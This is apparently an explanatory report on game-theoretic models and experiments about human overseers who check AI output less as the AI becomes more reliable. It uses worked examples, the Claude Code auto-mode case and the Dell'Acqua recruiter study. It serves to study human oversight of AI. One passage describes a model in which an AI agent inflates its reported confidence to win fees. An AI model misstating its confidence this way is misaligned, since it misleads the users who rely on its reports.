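# Human overseers who adjust their effort to AI reliability: game-theoretic models of feedback in human-AI teams

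## The overseer, the AI system and what each can change

In a human-AI team, an AI system produces outputs such as diagnoses, moderation decisions or computer code, and a person, the overseer, reviews them or takes over some cases. The overseer chooses how carefully to check, while the system's settings, which may be adjusted automatically or by whoever tunes it, determine which cases reach the overseer. Each choice depends on the other, because people tend to check less when the system seems accurate, and a well-tuned system sends fewer cases to someone who checks badly. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out where this mutual adjustment leads.

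Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, is a useful case because both decisions have recently shifted. The assistant runs commands on a developer's computer, and in its manual mode it stops to ask for permission, dozens or hundreds of times a day for a heavy user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most paid plans. An automated check now reviews each action, and users hear about an action mainly when the check has blocked it and the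 assistant cannot find another way.

These are the company's own figures, published in support of its own product change, and they need some care. A high approval rate proves little, since most commands are harmless and approving them is correct. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they were not working on their own code, so a missed command cost them next to nothing. And the fall over a session could come from tiredness as easily as from growing trust. Still, the case contains the whole loop:

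1. **Reliability shapes belief.** A developer who has approved several hundred harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too.
2. **Belief shapes effort.** Someone who expects no error reads less closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run on full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions and that experienced users grant it more freedom, though it notes that more ambitious tasks and a better product may also play a part.
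3. **Effort shapes the team's results.** A dangerous command that nobody reads goes through, however able the reader.
4. **Results shape the delegation policy**, the rule that settles which cases the human sees. Anthropic looked at how rarely people caught the planted command and moved most of the checking to software.

The loop then repeats, because the few prompts that still arrive differ from the earlier ones. A user might study each one or assume that the automated check has already dealt with anything serious.

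### What a fixed human accuracy leaves out

Learning to defer is a well-developed method in computer science for dividing cases between a model and a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard rule, which gives a case to the human expert when the expert is at least as likely as the model to get it right. The rule uses past data to estimate the expert's chance of being right and treats that chance as constant for each type of case.

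Suppose that on some group of cases the model is right 85 percent of the time, and that the human scored 90 percent in the trial that supplied the data. The rule therefore assigns those cases to the human. After a few months alongside a system that seldom errs, the human reads faster and scores 80 percent. The rule still assigns the cases to the human, so the team's accuracy on them is five points lower than if the model decided. Better estimation at the outset would not have helped, because the 90 percent figure was right when the engineers measured it.

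This assumption is common. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, observe that work on routing cases typically takes human accuracy and effort as given. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 experimental and field studies and found that the existing general frameworks mostly describe a team whose configuration is set in advance. Yet human accuracy varies a good deal even within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning.

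Mou and colleagues respond with a policy that tracks the expert's recent accuracy and hands over fewer decisions when it falls. The policy adapts to the expert, but in their simulations the expert's accuracy follows a set course over time that the policy cannot change. This differs from the case of an overseer who relaxes because the AI is accurate, where the system's own success causes the decline.

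Letting both sides adjust can change the kind of outcome as well as its size. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who hands a share of tasks to an AI and loses skill on tasks they no longer practise. If the share stays fixed, skill ends up at the same level wherever it starts. If the share rises whenever the AI outperforms the learner, there are two possible end points, high skill with little delegation or low skill with total delegation, and a small difference at the start can decide which one the learner reaches. Skill changes slowly, whereas an overseer can drop effort in an afternoon, but feedback can create more than one end point in oversight too.

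### Notation

Papers on this subject use conflicting notation, so this report translates them all into one set of symbols. Most of that notation comes from *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), a study of how to pay people who correct an AI's work.

*Effort*, e, ranges from 0 (accept everything) to 1 (full scrutiny); effort sustained over time is called vigilance. The *AI error rate*, p, is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, and reliability is 1 − p. The *perceived error rate* is what the overseer believes p to be, which can be far off. The *catch rate*, q(e), is the probability that an overseer exerting effort e finds and corrects an AI error. The *stake*, S, is what the overseer personally loses for each error that gets through, or gains for each one caught. The *delegation policy* determines d, the share of cases assigned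 to the human.

When the overseer reviews everything, the *team error rate*, meaning the share of final outputs that are wrong, is

p × (1 − q(e)).

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs with p = 0.05, so 50 contain errors. An overseer who reviews them all with a catch rate of 0.6 catches 30 errors, which leaves a team error rate of 2 percent. If the system instead hands over only 300 cases (d = 0.3) that contain 40 of the 50 errors, the overseer catches 24 at the same rate. That leaves 26 errors, or 2.6 percent, a small loss of accuracy for a large saving in work. But the catch rate may change, because the overseer has far fewer cases to read and now meets an error in more than one case in eight instead of one in twenty. If the catch rate rises to 0.9, only 14 errors remain and the team does better than under full review. The catch rate could just as well fall if the overseer assumes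 that the system has already sorted everything out. A calculation that holds q constant leaves out both of these possible changes.

The formula assumes that overseers never change a correct output to a wrong one. Real overseers do, as the mammography figures show, so more checking does not necessarily improve the results where false alarms are frequent.

The table shows how the same quantities appear in two of the models.

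| Quantity | Symbol | Yin and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | e | e | s |
| AI error rate | p | p | 1 − p_a |
| Catch rate | q(e) | q(e) | φ(s) × p_w (detects the error, then redoes the task correctly) |
| Stake | S | R, in the case of a flat reward per correct output | b_W + ℓ_W (benefit of success plus loss from failure) |
| Share of cases going to the human | d | 1 (the human reviews everything) | 1 − d, and the worker chooses it |

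The last row is the easiest to misread. Huang and colleagues use d for the probability that a worker gives the task to the AI, so their d rises as the human does less. Huang and Vishnoi use p for a similar quantity, unrelated to the error rate.

### Responses and resting points

A *best response* is the choice that serves one player best, given what the other is doing. If one flatmate always does the washing-up, the best response of another who dislikes the job is to leave dishes in the sink. The overseer's best response is a level of effort for each delegation policy and error rate, and the AI side's is a delegation policy for each level of effort. The AI side counts as a player as long as someone, or some training procedure, adjusts its policy towards a goal, whether or not the AI system itself wants anything.

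A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, because no driver gains by switching sides alone. Everyone driving on the right is another. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) points out that when several equilibria exist, the mathematics does not explain which one people will reach. An equilibrium also need not be good for anyone. For example, an overseer who checks nothing and a system that sends nothing can be best responses to each other.

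In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits first and anticipates the other's best response. For example, a shop sets its prices knowing roughly how much customers will buy at each price, and customers then decide how much to buy. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses this order of moves. An employer decides whether the human or the AI has the final say, and the human then chooses how hard to work. Since a better AI makes the human work less, an employer who looks ahead may prefer a worse AI than the technology allows. Which concept suits a real deployment depends on who can commit. A vendor that studies its users and then ships a fixed policy commits first, as the shop does. A policy that retunes itself every week on recent results, with no forecast of how people will react, is closer to the simultaneous game.

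Neither definition guarantees that the players will reach an equilibrium. An equilibrium is *stable* if both players return to it after a small disturbance. For example, two people talking in a noisy café may each speak up when the other does. If each responds to a rise in the other's volume with a smaller rise, a sudden burst of volume dies away, but if each responds with a larger one, they end up shouting, even though both would have stayed at a quieter level had nothing disturbed them. Hila adds that equilibria for users of AI are only locally stable. A person keeps to a habit of use while enough outputs are acceptable, but abandons it once errors have reduced trust below some threshold.

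The last concept, *moral hazard*, explains why the overseer's choice so often disappoints the employer. People put in too little effort when the work is burdensome, nobody observes it and someone else benefits. For example, a decorator on a fixed price can skip the undercoat, and the customer won't find out for two years. The problem is severe when the work is checking an AI's output. In the setting that Yin and colleagues describe, the laziest strategy is to submit the output unchanged, and when it is correct, it is identical to output that someone spent ten minutes verifying.

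### Three families of model

**Fixed-AI models** hold the system constant and describe how a rational person responds to it. They draw mainly on the economics of hidden effort. Athey and colleagues, for instance, adapted a 1997 model of authority in organisations by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. In a typical result, from *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus the ratio of effort cost to stake. With an effort cost of 1 and a stake of 10, somebody who would be right 90 percent of the time accepts an AI that is right 81 percent of the time, even without bias or laziness. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people also put in less effort as assistance improves, and when the AI is unreliable, the lost effort can outweigh the help and reduce output.

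**Adaptive-delegation models** let the policy respond to the human as well. Their practical background is supervisory control, the engineering study of people who monitor machines such as autopilots and process plants and step in when something goes wrong. Researchers in that field use the term automation complacency for the drop in attention that can follow a long run without faults. The newer models differ in what the policy reacts to. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system learns when to ask a limited pool of reviewers, but it receives feedback only on the cases it sends them, so a poor policy also limits the evidence that would reveal its mistakes. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) designs the AI around a person whose reliance depends on how often the two agree when that person feels confident. Because agreement is not the same as accuracy, the person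 in such a model would come to trust an AI that shares their mistakes. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) moves control back and forth between the human and the AI. In one of its simulated runs, takeovers become more likely after incidents, while during quiet spells under human control, checking falls and a return to the AI becomes more likely.

In most of these models, the AI system's objective is for the team to be right. Any conflict with the overseer arises because oversight takes effort, which the system's objective may leave out.

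**Strategic-AI models** drop the assumption that the AI side shares the team's goal. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, stress that anyone who delegates to AI agents must consider the interests of the companies that provide them. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model such interests formally in *The Confidence Game*. An AI agent reports how confident it is and earns a fee each time the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The user's best response is to delegate when the perceived chance of success exceeds 1 − (cost of doing the task oneself − fee) / value of the task. For a task worth 10, with a cost of 4 to do it oneself and a fee of 1, the threshold is 70 percent. An agent whose true chance of success is 60 percent can therefore earn the fee by raising the user's estimate from 60 to 75 percent. The agent is restrained by the damage that a visible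 failure does to its later business.

The inspection game is an older, related model that analysts developed with arms-control treaties in mind. It also applies to ticket checks on a tram. Checking would be a waste of time if every passenger paid, but few would pay if nobody checked, so the inspector checks at random. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, a passenger who cares only about money is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check is one in twenty. Huang and colleagues note that in economic models of monitoring and auditing, an institution controls the checking. In a human-AI team, however, the human overseer often controls it and has moral hazard problems of their own.

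### A running example

One numerical example shows how the models work. Let the catch rate be q(e) = e, so that half effort catches half the errors. Let effort reduce the overseer's payoff by 2.5 × e² per case, and let the stake be S = 10 in the same units. We first assume that the overseer reviews every case and knows the error rate p.

The squared term makes the cost rise faster as effort increases. Raising effort from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the cost, whereas raising it from 0.8 to full scrutiny adds 0.9. This is plausible for most reviewing, because a glance catches the obvious mistakes but finding the last few requires redoing the work. Yin and colleagues illustrate their model with the same catch rate and a cost of ½ × e², one fifth of the cost used here. The straight-line catch rate is harder to defend, since attention normally brings diminishing returns, but it keeps the algebra short.

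With these numbers a missed error hurts the overseer four times as much as a full check costs. The overseer's expected payoff per case is

−10 × p × (1 − e) − 2.5 × e².

The first part is the expected loss from errors the overseer misses, which falls as effort rises. The second is the disutility of the effort, which the overseer bears on every case, including those where the AI was right. The overseer's best response is the effort level e that minimizes the sum of the two for a given p.

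## How much checking is worth the effort

A little more effort is worth making as long as it saves the overseer more than it costs. Let c(e) be the cost of effort and c′(e) the rate at which that cost rises as effort increases. The saving from a bit more effort is the chance that the output is wrong, times the stake, times the resulting gain in the catch rate. The overseer therefore raises effort until

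c′(e) = p × S × q′(e).

An overseer accepts everything if even a brief look isn't worth the effort, and checks fully if the last bit of scrutiny still is.

The error rate and the stake enter this formula only as a product, so halving the AI's error rate reduces effort exactly as much as halving the overseer's stake would. A well-informed overseer checks a more accurate AI less because there are fewer errors to find.

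In the running example q(e) = e, so q′(e) = 1, and the cost of 2.5 × e² rises at the rate 5e. Setting 5e equal to 10p gives

e = 2p,

with full scrutiny once half or more of the outputs are wrong. Below that point the team error rate is p × (1 − 2p).

| AI error rate | Effort | AI errors per 1,000 outputs | Caught | Missed | Team error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 80 | 8% |
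| 25% | 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 125 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 4.5% |

Cutting the AI's error rate from 40 to 25 percent makes the team worse, because per 1,000 tasks the AI makes 150 fewer errors but the overseer catches 195 fewer. When the rate falls from 25 to 10 percent, the AI again makes 150 fewer errors, but the overseer catches only 105 fewer, so the team improves. The team's error rate is therefore highest when the AI's is 25 percent. Final quality is the same at AI error rates of 10 and 40 percent, though the overseer works far less hard at 10 percent.

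A better AI hurts the team when a 1 percent cut in its error rate p raises the share of errors the overseer misses by more than 1 percent. At p = 40 percent, the overseer misses a fifth of the errors, and a 1 percent cut in p raises that share by 4 percent. At p = 10 percent, the overseer misses four fifths of them, and the same cut raises the share by only a quarter of a percent.

### What the hump depends on

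The hump can also matter for AI systems good enough to deploy, because its position depends on the stake. When the catch rate rises linearly with effort and the cost rises with the square of effort, the top lies where p equals the cost of a full check divided by the stake, here 2.5/10, or 25 percent. With a stake of 50, it lies at 5 percent. At that stake, the overseer fully checks an AI with a 10 percent error rate and catches every error, but puts only half the effort into checking one with a 5 percent error rate and misses half its errors. Under this model, the problem in high-stakes work therefore arises among fairly accurate systems, although the top of the hump is also lower, at 2.5 percent instead of 12.5. If a full check costs more than the stake, there is no hump.

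The result also requires overseers to adjust their effort to the AI's error rate. If an overseer always worked at half effort, the final error rates in the four rows of the table would be 20, 12.5, 5 and 2.5 percent, and every improvement in the AI would improve the final output.

Full effort must also catch nearly all errors. If the most careful check finds only 60 percent of them, human checking contributes little even when the AI is bad, so the team loses less when that checking declines. In this case, improving the AI from 40 to 25 percent errors lowers the team error rate from 28.5 to 20.5 percent.

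The most fragile assumption is that the catch rate rises in a straight line with effort. If checking has diminishing returns instead, for example q(e) = 1 − exp(−3e) at the same cost and stake, the hump disappears. The team's error rate falls from 8.6 percent to 7.0 percent as the AI's falls from 40 to 25 percent, and then to 4.5 percent when the AI errs 10 percent of the time. The first 15-point improvement in the AI still gains the team less than two points. Reduced checking cancels much of the AI's progress under either assumption, but whether quality actually declines depends on how quickly the returns to checking diminish, which someone would have to measure for the job in question.

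### Doing the job by hand

The overseer in the running example has to work from the AI's output, but many workers can also do the task themselves. Huang and colleagues model a worker who chooses whether to do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result.

In their main numerical example the worker gets 75 percent of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65 percent right. The worker's stake is 14, made up of a benefit of 8 from success and a loss of 6 from failure. Doing the task by hand costs between 0 and 5, depending on how fast the worker is, while full checking costs 1 and using the AI costs nothing. The chance that checking detects an error is

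1 − 1/(1 + 2 × α × effort),

where α measures the worker's skill at checking. At full effort a worker with α = 0.1 detects 17 percent of errors and one with α = 0.8 detects 62 percent. The curve flattens as effort rises, so checking has diminishing returns. A worker who detects an error redoes the task, at the full cost of doing it by hand and with the usual 75 percent chance of success.

A worker who checks so badly that checking is pointless will delegate either every task or none. Delegating a task to the AI lowers the chance of success by ten points, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. The worker delegates everything if the effort of doing a task by hand would reduce the payoff by more than 1.4, and nothing if it would reduce it by less. The worker doesn't split the tasks because the payoff is linear in the share delegated. If delegating one task is worth 0.1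 more than doing it by hand, delegating a hundred is worth 10 more. When the gain per task is this small, a slight change in the worker's speed or the AI's accuracy can turn it into a loss, and the worker then stops delegating altogether.

The institution sees the same choices differently. In the example it values success at 26 against the worker's 14 and counts only 30 percent of the worker's effort cost. A worker's value to it is therefore 26 × success rate − 12 − 0.3 × worker's cost, and it requires at least 6.4. The published values give these results for five workers:

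| Worker | Cost by hand | Checking skill α | Best choice for the worker | Value without AI | Value with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, strong checker | 4.0 | 0.80 | Delegate and check | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Average speed, strong checker | 2.5 | 0.80 | Delegate and check | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Average speed, weak checker | 2.5 | 0.10 | Delegate unchecked | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Fast, middling checker | 1.0 | 0.36 | Delegate and check | 7.2 | 7.0 |
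| Fast, weak checker | 1.0 | 0.10 | Work by hand | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The AI makes good checkers more valuable, including the slow one, who previously fell short of the institution's standard. It makes the average-speed worker who checks badly much less valuable, because that worker values the saved effort more than the lost accuracy, while the institution cares mostly about accuracy.

A fast worker whose checking skill is just below 0.35 does everything by hand, while one just above it delegates everything and checks at about three quarters of full effort. The success rate drops from 75 to 74 percent at that point, so a small gain in checking skill makes the worker slightly less valuable. A more accurate AI can cause a larger drop. If its accuracy rises from 65 to 70 percent, the fast worker who checks badly stops working by hand and delegates without checking. The share of correct results falls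 from 75 to 70 percent, and the worker's value falls from 7.2 to 6.2, below the required standard.

Huang and colleagues chose the parameters to make these thresholds visible, so we can infer little about any real workplace from the sizes of the effects. The thresholds are also sharp partly because of how the model is built. When the model includes a small cost that grows with the square of the delegated share, some workers split their tasks between themselves and the AI. Among the weakest checkers, the workers who do this are those whose cost of doing the tasks by hand is between 1.4 and 1.6. Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes the thresholds less sharp. In both variations, strong checkers still gain and weak ones still lose.

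They also fit the model to one clinician from a chest X-ray dataset, counting a reading as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician using the AI got 15. From this they infer that the clinician detected 9 percent of the AI's errors and would do better working without it. But that estimate depends on one extra correct case, and they had excluded cases in which the clinician appeared to override a correct AI reading. The exercise shows how to estimate the model's parameters from hospital records, which is all they claim for it.

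### Help that sometimes fails

In the running example, an AI output is either right or wrong, but AI systems also differ in how much they contribute when they work. A coding assistant might complete one function or a whole module, and a new version may do more each time it succeeds while failing just as often. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* separates proficiency, the size of this contribution, from reliability, the chance that the AI works at all. With reliability held constant, a more proficient AI can lower expected output.

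The worker in this model chooses effort before knowing whether the AI will succeed. Effort and the AI's help add up to a total input, and output rises with that input but with diminishing returns. Suppose that an input of x produces x − x²/2 as long as x is at most 1, that the worker maximizes average output minus 0.3 times effort, and that the AI works 80 percent of the time. Without AI, the worker's best effort is 0.7, which produces 0.455. If the AI contributes 0.5 when it works, or 0.4 on average, the worker does best by cutting effort by 0.4, to 0.3. Average input stays at 0.7, but it is 0.8 when the AI works and only 0.3 when it fails. Because returns diminish, the extra output when the AI works doesn't make up for the output lost when it fails, and average output falls to 0.435. If the AI contributes 0.875 when it works, the worker makes no effort and average output is 0.394.

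In general, whether a more proficient AI raises or lowers output depends on how quickly returns diminish. If f(x) is the output from input x, the ratio −f″(x)/f′(x) is the proportional rate at which extra input loses its value. Economists call this ratio absolute risk aversion when f measures how much someone values money. If the ratio rises with x, as in the example, a more proficient AI lowers output while the worker still makes some effort. Once effort reaches zero, the worker can't reduce it further, so additional gains in proficiency raise output again. If the ratio falls with x, as it does when output grows with the logarithm of input, more proficiency always raises output.

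Some standard production functions meet the condition over part of their range, but the most familiar diminishing-returns curves do not. The condition is most plausible for tasks with a ceiling, such as filling in a form, which cannot be improved once it is correct.

Tasks of this kind also make it easy to see when effort drops. Let each unit of input add β to output until the task is complete, and let each unit of effort cost γ, which is less than β. If the AI's contribution would be enough to finish the job, extra effort matters only when the AI fails. The worker therefore does the whole job only while the chance of failure times β is at least γ, which means while reliability is no higher than

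(β − γ)/β.

With β = 1 and γ = 0.3, the threshold is 70 percent. Suppose the worker has no relevant skill and the AI can do the whole job when it works. At 70 percent reliability, the worker prepares for failure and the task always gets done, but at 71 percent the worker makes no effort and the task gets done only 71 percent of the time. Output then rises as the AI becomes more reliable, but it returns to its earlier level only when the AI never fails. The worker's choice follows the same best-response formula as before, with the chance of failure as p and the value of the lost output as the stake. Effort falls all at once instead of gradually because its cost is constant here.

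The paradox disappears if the AI is fully reliable or if the worker can tell whether it has worked before deciding how much to do. It survives when the worker gets only an imperfect signal. The result therefore applies best where judging the AI's output is hard, or where people plan their time before the output arrives. (The paper's other model, in which effort builds skill, concerns a slower process.)

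### When attention is the cost

The models so far treat effort as a single quantity and assume the rate at which it catches errors. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, starts instead from what the person learns. A person begins with a belief and can look into a case as closely as they like, but the effort required is proportional to the uncertainty they remove. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses this theory to study people who receive a machine's prediction before deciding.

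In the model, a person accepts or rejects cases that are either good or bad, and gains 1 for each correct decision. Attention lowers this payoff by λ times the reduction in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The person does not examine a case if the chance that it is good is below 1/(exp(1/λ) + 1) or above exp(1/λ)/(exp(1/λ) + 1). If λ is about 0.46, these limits are 10 and 90 percent, so someone who is already 95 percent sure that a case is good accepts it without looking. Between the limits, the person looks closely enough to be right 90 percent of the time, whatever they believed at the start.

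As a result, an overseer who accepts or rejects AI outputs, with the same attention cost, makes the wrong decision in 10 percent of cases whether the AI errs 40, 25 or 10 percent of the time. Over this range, each improvement in the AI saves attention but leaves the final accuracy unchanged, so there is a plateau where the running example has a hump. Below 10 percent, the overseer accepts everything unread, and every further improvement in the AI raises the final accuracy.

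Boyacı and colleagues study a machine that settles part of a question. For example, a loan application might be sound only if both the finances and the business plan are sound. If 8 percent of applications are sound, a lender with the attention cost above rejects every application unread, because 8 percent is below the lower limit. Out of 10,000 applications, the lender wrongly rejects 800.

Now a machine checks the finances without error and passes 2,000 applications, of which 40 percent are sound. The lender rejects the other 8,000 without effort, reads the 2,000 and decides 90 percent of them correctly, wrongly rejecting 125 and wrongly accepting 75. Mistakes have fallen from 800 to 200, but before the machine was introduced, the lender read no applications and wrongly accepted none.

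The machine increased effort here because it replaced near-certainty with doubt. It can also reduce effort by making the lender so confident that reading is no longer worthwhile. Boyacı and colleagues prove that machine input of this kind never lowers overall accuracy, although it can raise either effort or the rate of wrong acceptances. When the person would have examined the case with or without the machine, it raises effort only if attention is hard enough to spare, so a machine bought to relieve busy people can give them more work.

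The accuracy guarantee assumes that the machine's partial answer is correct and that the person knows exactly what it implies. It also covers only the total number of mistakes, with every mistake counted equally. For a lender who loses far more on a bad loan than on a missed good one, 75 new bad loans could outweigh 675 fewer wrongful rejections, and the model would need different payoffs to represent that lender's choice.

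### The overseer's optimum and the organisation's

Less checking may not be a problem if there are fewer errors to find. Redoing a calculator's sums by hand, for example, would waste an organisation's staff time. The running example partly supports this objection. When the AI's error rate falls from 40 to 25 percent, the overseer's expected loss from missed errors rises from 0.80 to 1.25 per case, but the cost of effort falls from 1.60 to 0.63, so the total falls from 2.40 to 1.88. If the overseer's stake covers all the harm that an error does, the team is better off with the more accurate AI, even though the team makes more mistakes. Judging the new system by the team error rate alone would then lead to the wrong conclusion that it had failed.

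The conclusion changes when errors also hurt other people. Suppose the organisation loses 50 in total from each missed error, while the overseer still loses 10. If the organisation also bears the full cost of the overseer's effort, for instance through wages, it would want effort of 10p, capped at 1. This is up to five times what the overseer chooses.

| AI error rate | Overseer's effort | Effort the organisation wants | Organisation's cost per case at the overseer's effort | Cost at the effort it wants |
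|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.60 | 2.50 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.88 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.10 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.88 |

Reducing the AI's error rate from 40 to 25 percent now raises the organisation's costs from 5.60 to 6.88 per case. When an error costs more than about 22, the extra mistakes outweigh the saved effort, and the organisation would have done better to keep the less accurate AI. Full checking is not always best for the organisation either. At a 5 percent error rate, its best choice is half effort, which lets half of the errors through.

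The same distinction applies in the other models. According to Huang and colleagues, giving the worker an AI could never reduce the worker's value to the institution if the institution weighed success, failure and effort exactly as the worker does. The losses in their example arise because the institution puts about six times as much weight on success, relative to effort, as the worker does. In the model of unreliable help, too, a more proficient AI never leaves the worker worse off, because the worker can always keep effort unchanged and produce at least as much as before. In the example with the quadratic curve, output falls from 0.455 to 0.394, while the worker's payoff after accounting for effort rises from 0.245 to 0.394.

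Low effort is therefore a problem only to the extent that the overseer's stake is smaller than the full loss from an error, or that the organisation values the overseer's time less than the overseer does. Neither can be inferred from a low catch rate alone. In the running example, the organisation's loss from weak checking peaks at 4.38 per case when the AI's error rate is 25 percent, and falls to 0.40 at 5 percent because there are few errors left to catch. This decline assumes that all errors are equally damaging. If the errors that remain in an accurate system are the more damaging ones, the loss can stay large. Raising the overseer's stake from 10 to 50 would remove the gap in this example, but few employees could bear a loss of that size, and the organisation can pay them for effort instead only if it has some way to observe it.

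## What experiments show about effort as AI accuracy rises

If the models are right, people who know how accurate an AI is will check it less when it is more accurate. To test this, an experimenter has to vary the AI's accuracy, hold the cases and the pay constant, and record how hard people check. Few experiments do all three. The idea predates modern AI and comes from research on people who monitored automated machinery.

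### Watching reliable machines

In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. They noticed far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept switching between high and low. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found this kind of complacency in both novices and experts. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites the same review for the claim that complacency gets worse when people have several tasks at once.

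Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments of this kind counted missed failures without establishing how often people should have checked the machine. Someone who checks a reliable machine as often as its failure rate warrants will still miss some failures that happen between checks. Only someone who checks less often than that is complacent. In the running example, the overseer misses 90 percent of the errors when the AI's error rate is 5 percent. An experimenter might call this negligence, although the overseer's stake justifies no more effort.

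Research on visual search suggests that people may also miss rare things even when they are trying to find them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists, airport screeners and drivers show the same weakness, which is hard to eliminate. The overseer of an accurate AI is in a similar position, because the AI's errors are the rare targets.

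Yet Wolfe's figures don't produce the hump from the running example. In 1,000 images, the searchers would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare, so many fewer errors get through in the rare case. The higher miss rate may also come partly from searchers needing more evidence before they report a target, rather than from less looking. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) study the effect as this kind of shift in criterion in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Needing more evidence of something that hardly ever occurs is reasonable. But effort probably plays some part, since intrinsic motivation reduces the effect.

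### The recruiters

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tests the prediction with AI advice. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job, based only on whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of an application. He paid them an average of $40.25 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

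He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations that were right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, and he told them which accuracy to expect. Everyone judged four applications alone and then eight under their assigned condition, with feedback on each. They then judged 32 more without feedback. The main results cover those 32 applications and only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. In the table, each AI group's time, clicks and accuracy are the no-AI average plus the estimated difference, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.

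| Group | Followed the AI | Time per application | Clicks | Correct decisions | Accuracy score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 s | 8.1 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% AI | 53% | 30.2 s | 8.7 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% AI | 74% | 18.8 s | 8.2 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| 99% AI | 85% | 18.8 s | 8.1 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The recruiters clearly noticed the AI's quality, since they followed a more accurate AI more often. Those with the 75 percent AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group, with a standard error of under three seconds.

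Recruiters with the 85 and 99 percent accurate AIs spent about as long as those with no AI, and the small differences could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that good AI makes people work less than they otherwise would, as the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" suggests. It does show that the least accurate AI made people slower. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes a similar pattern among human inspectors, who sometimes work harder to make up for a poor partner. The number of clicks did not differ significantly between the groups, so recruiters opened about as much of each application whichever AI they had. Those with the least accurate AI may have spent the extra ten seconds reading more closely or puzzling over a recommendation they didn't trust.

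The evidence that the worse AI led to better decisions is much weaker. The 75 percent group made the right decision one percentage point more often than the 85 percent group, and a gap that size would appear by chance about half the time (p ≈ 0.5). The 75 percent group also led by 0.21 on the ten-point score (p between 0.05 and 0.06). This score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so some of the lead may come from better-placed confidence instead of better decisions. Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance.

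He also attributes the benefit to experienced recruiters and to learning. With the 75 percent AI, experienced recruiters beat experienced recruiters without AI by 3.1 points, and inexperienced recruiters beat their unaided counterparts by 0.4, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two gains differ. The lead of all recruiters with this AI over unaided recruiters was 3.3 points in the first 16 scored applications and 3.1 in the last 16, so if they learned to work better with the AI, they had finished learning before the scoring began.

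Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters were given different descriptions of their AI as well as different accuracy figures. Those with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the worse AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Either the words or the numbers could have caused the difference in time. Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more optimistic about time and effort. No direct replication appears to have come out, and the study is still a working paper. Dell'Acqua's own institute, the HBS AI Institute, cites the 2022 version in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* and calls the advantage of the worse AI "clear and striking", which the accuracy results do not justify.

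### Whether the AI would do better alone

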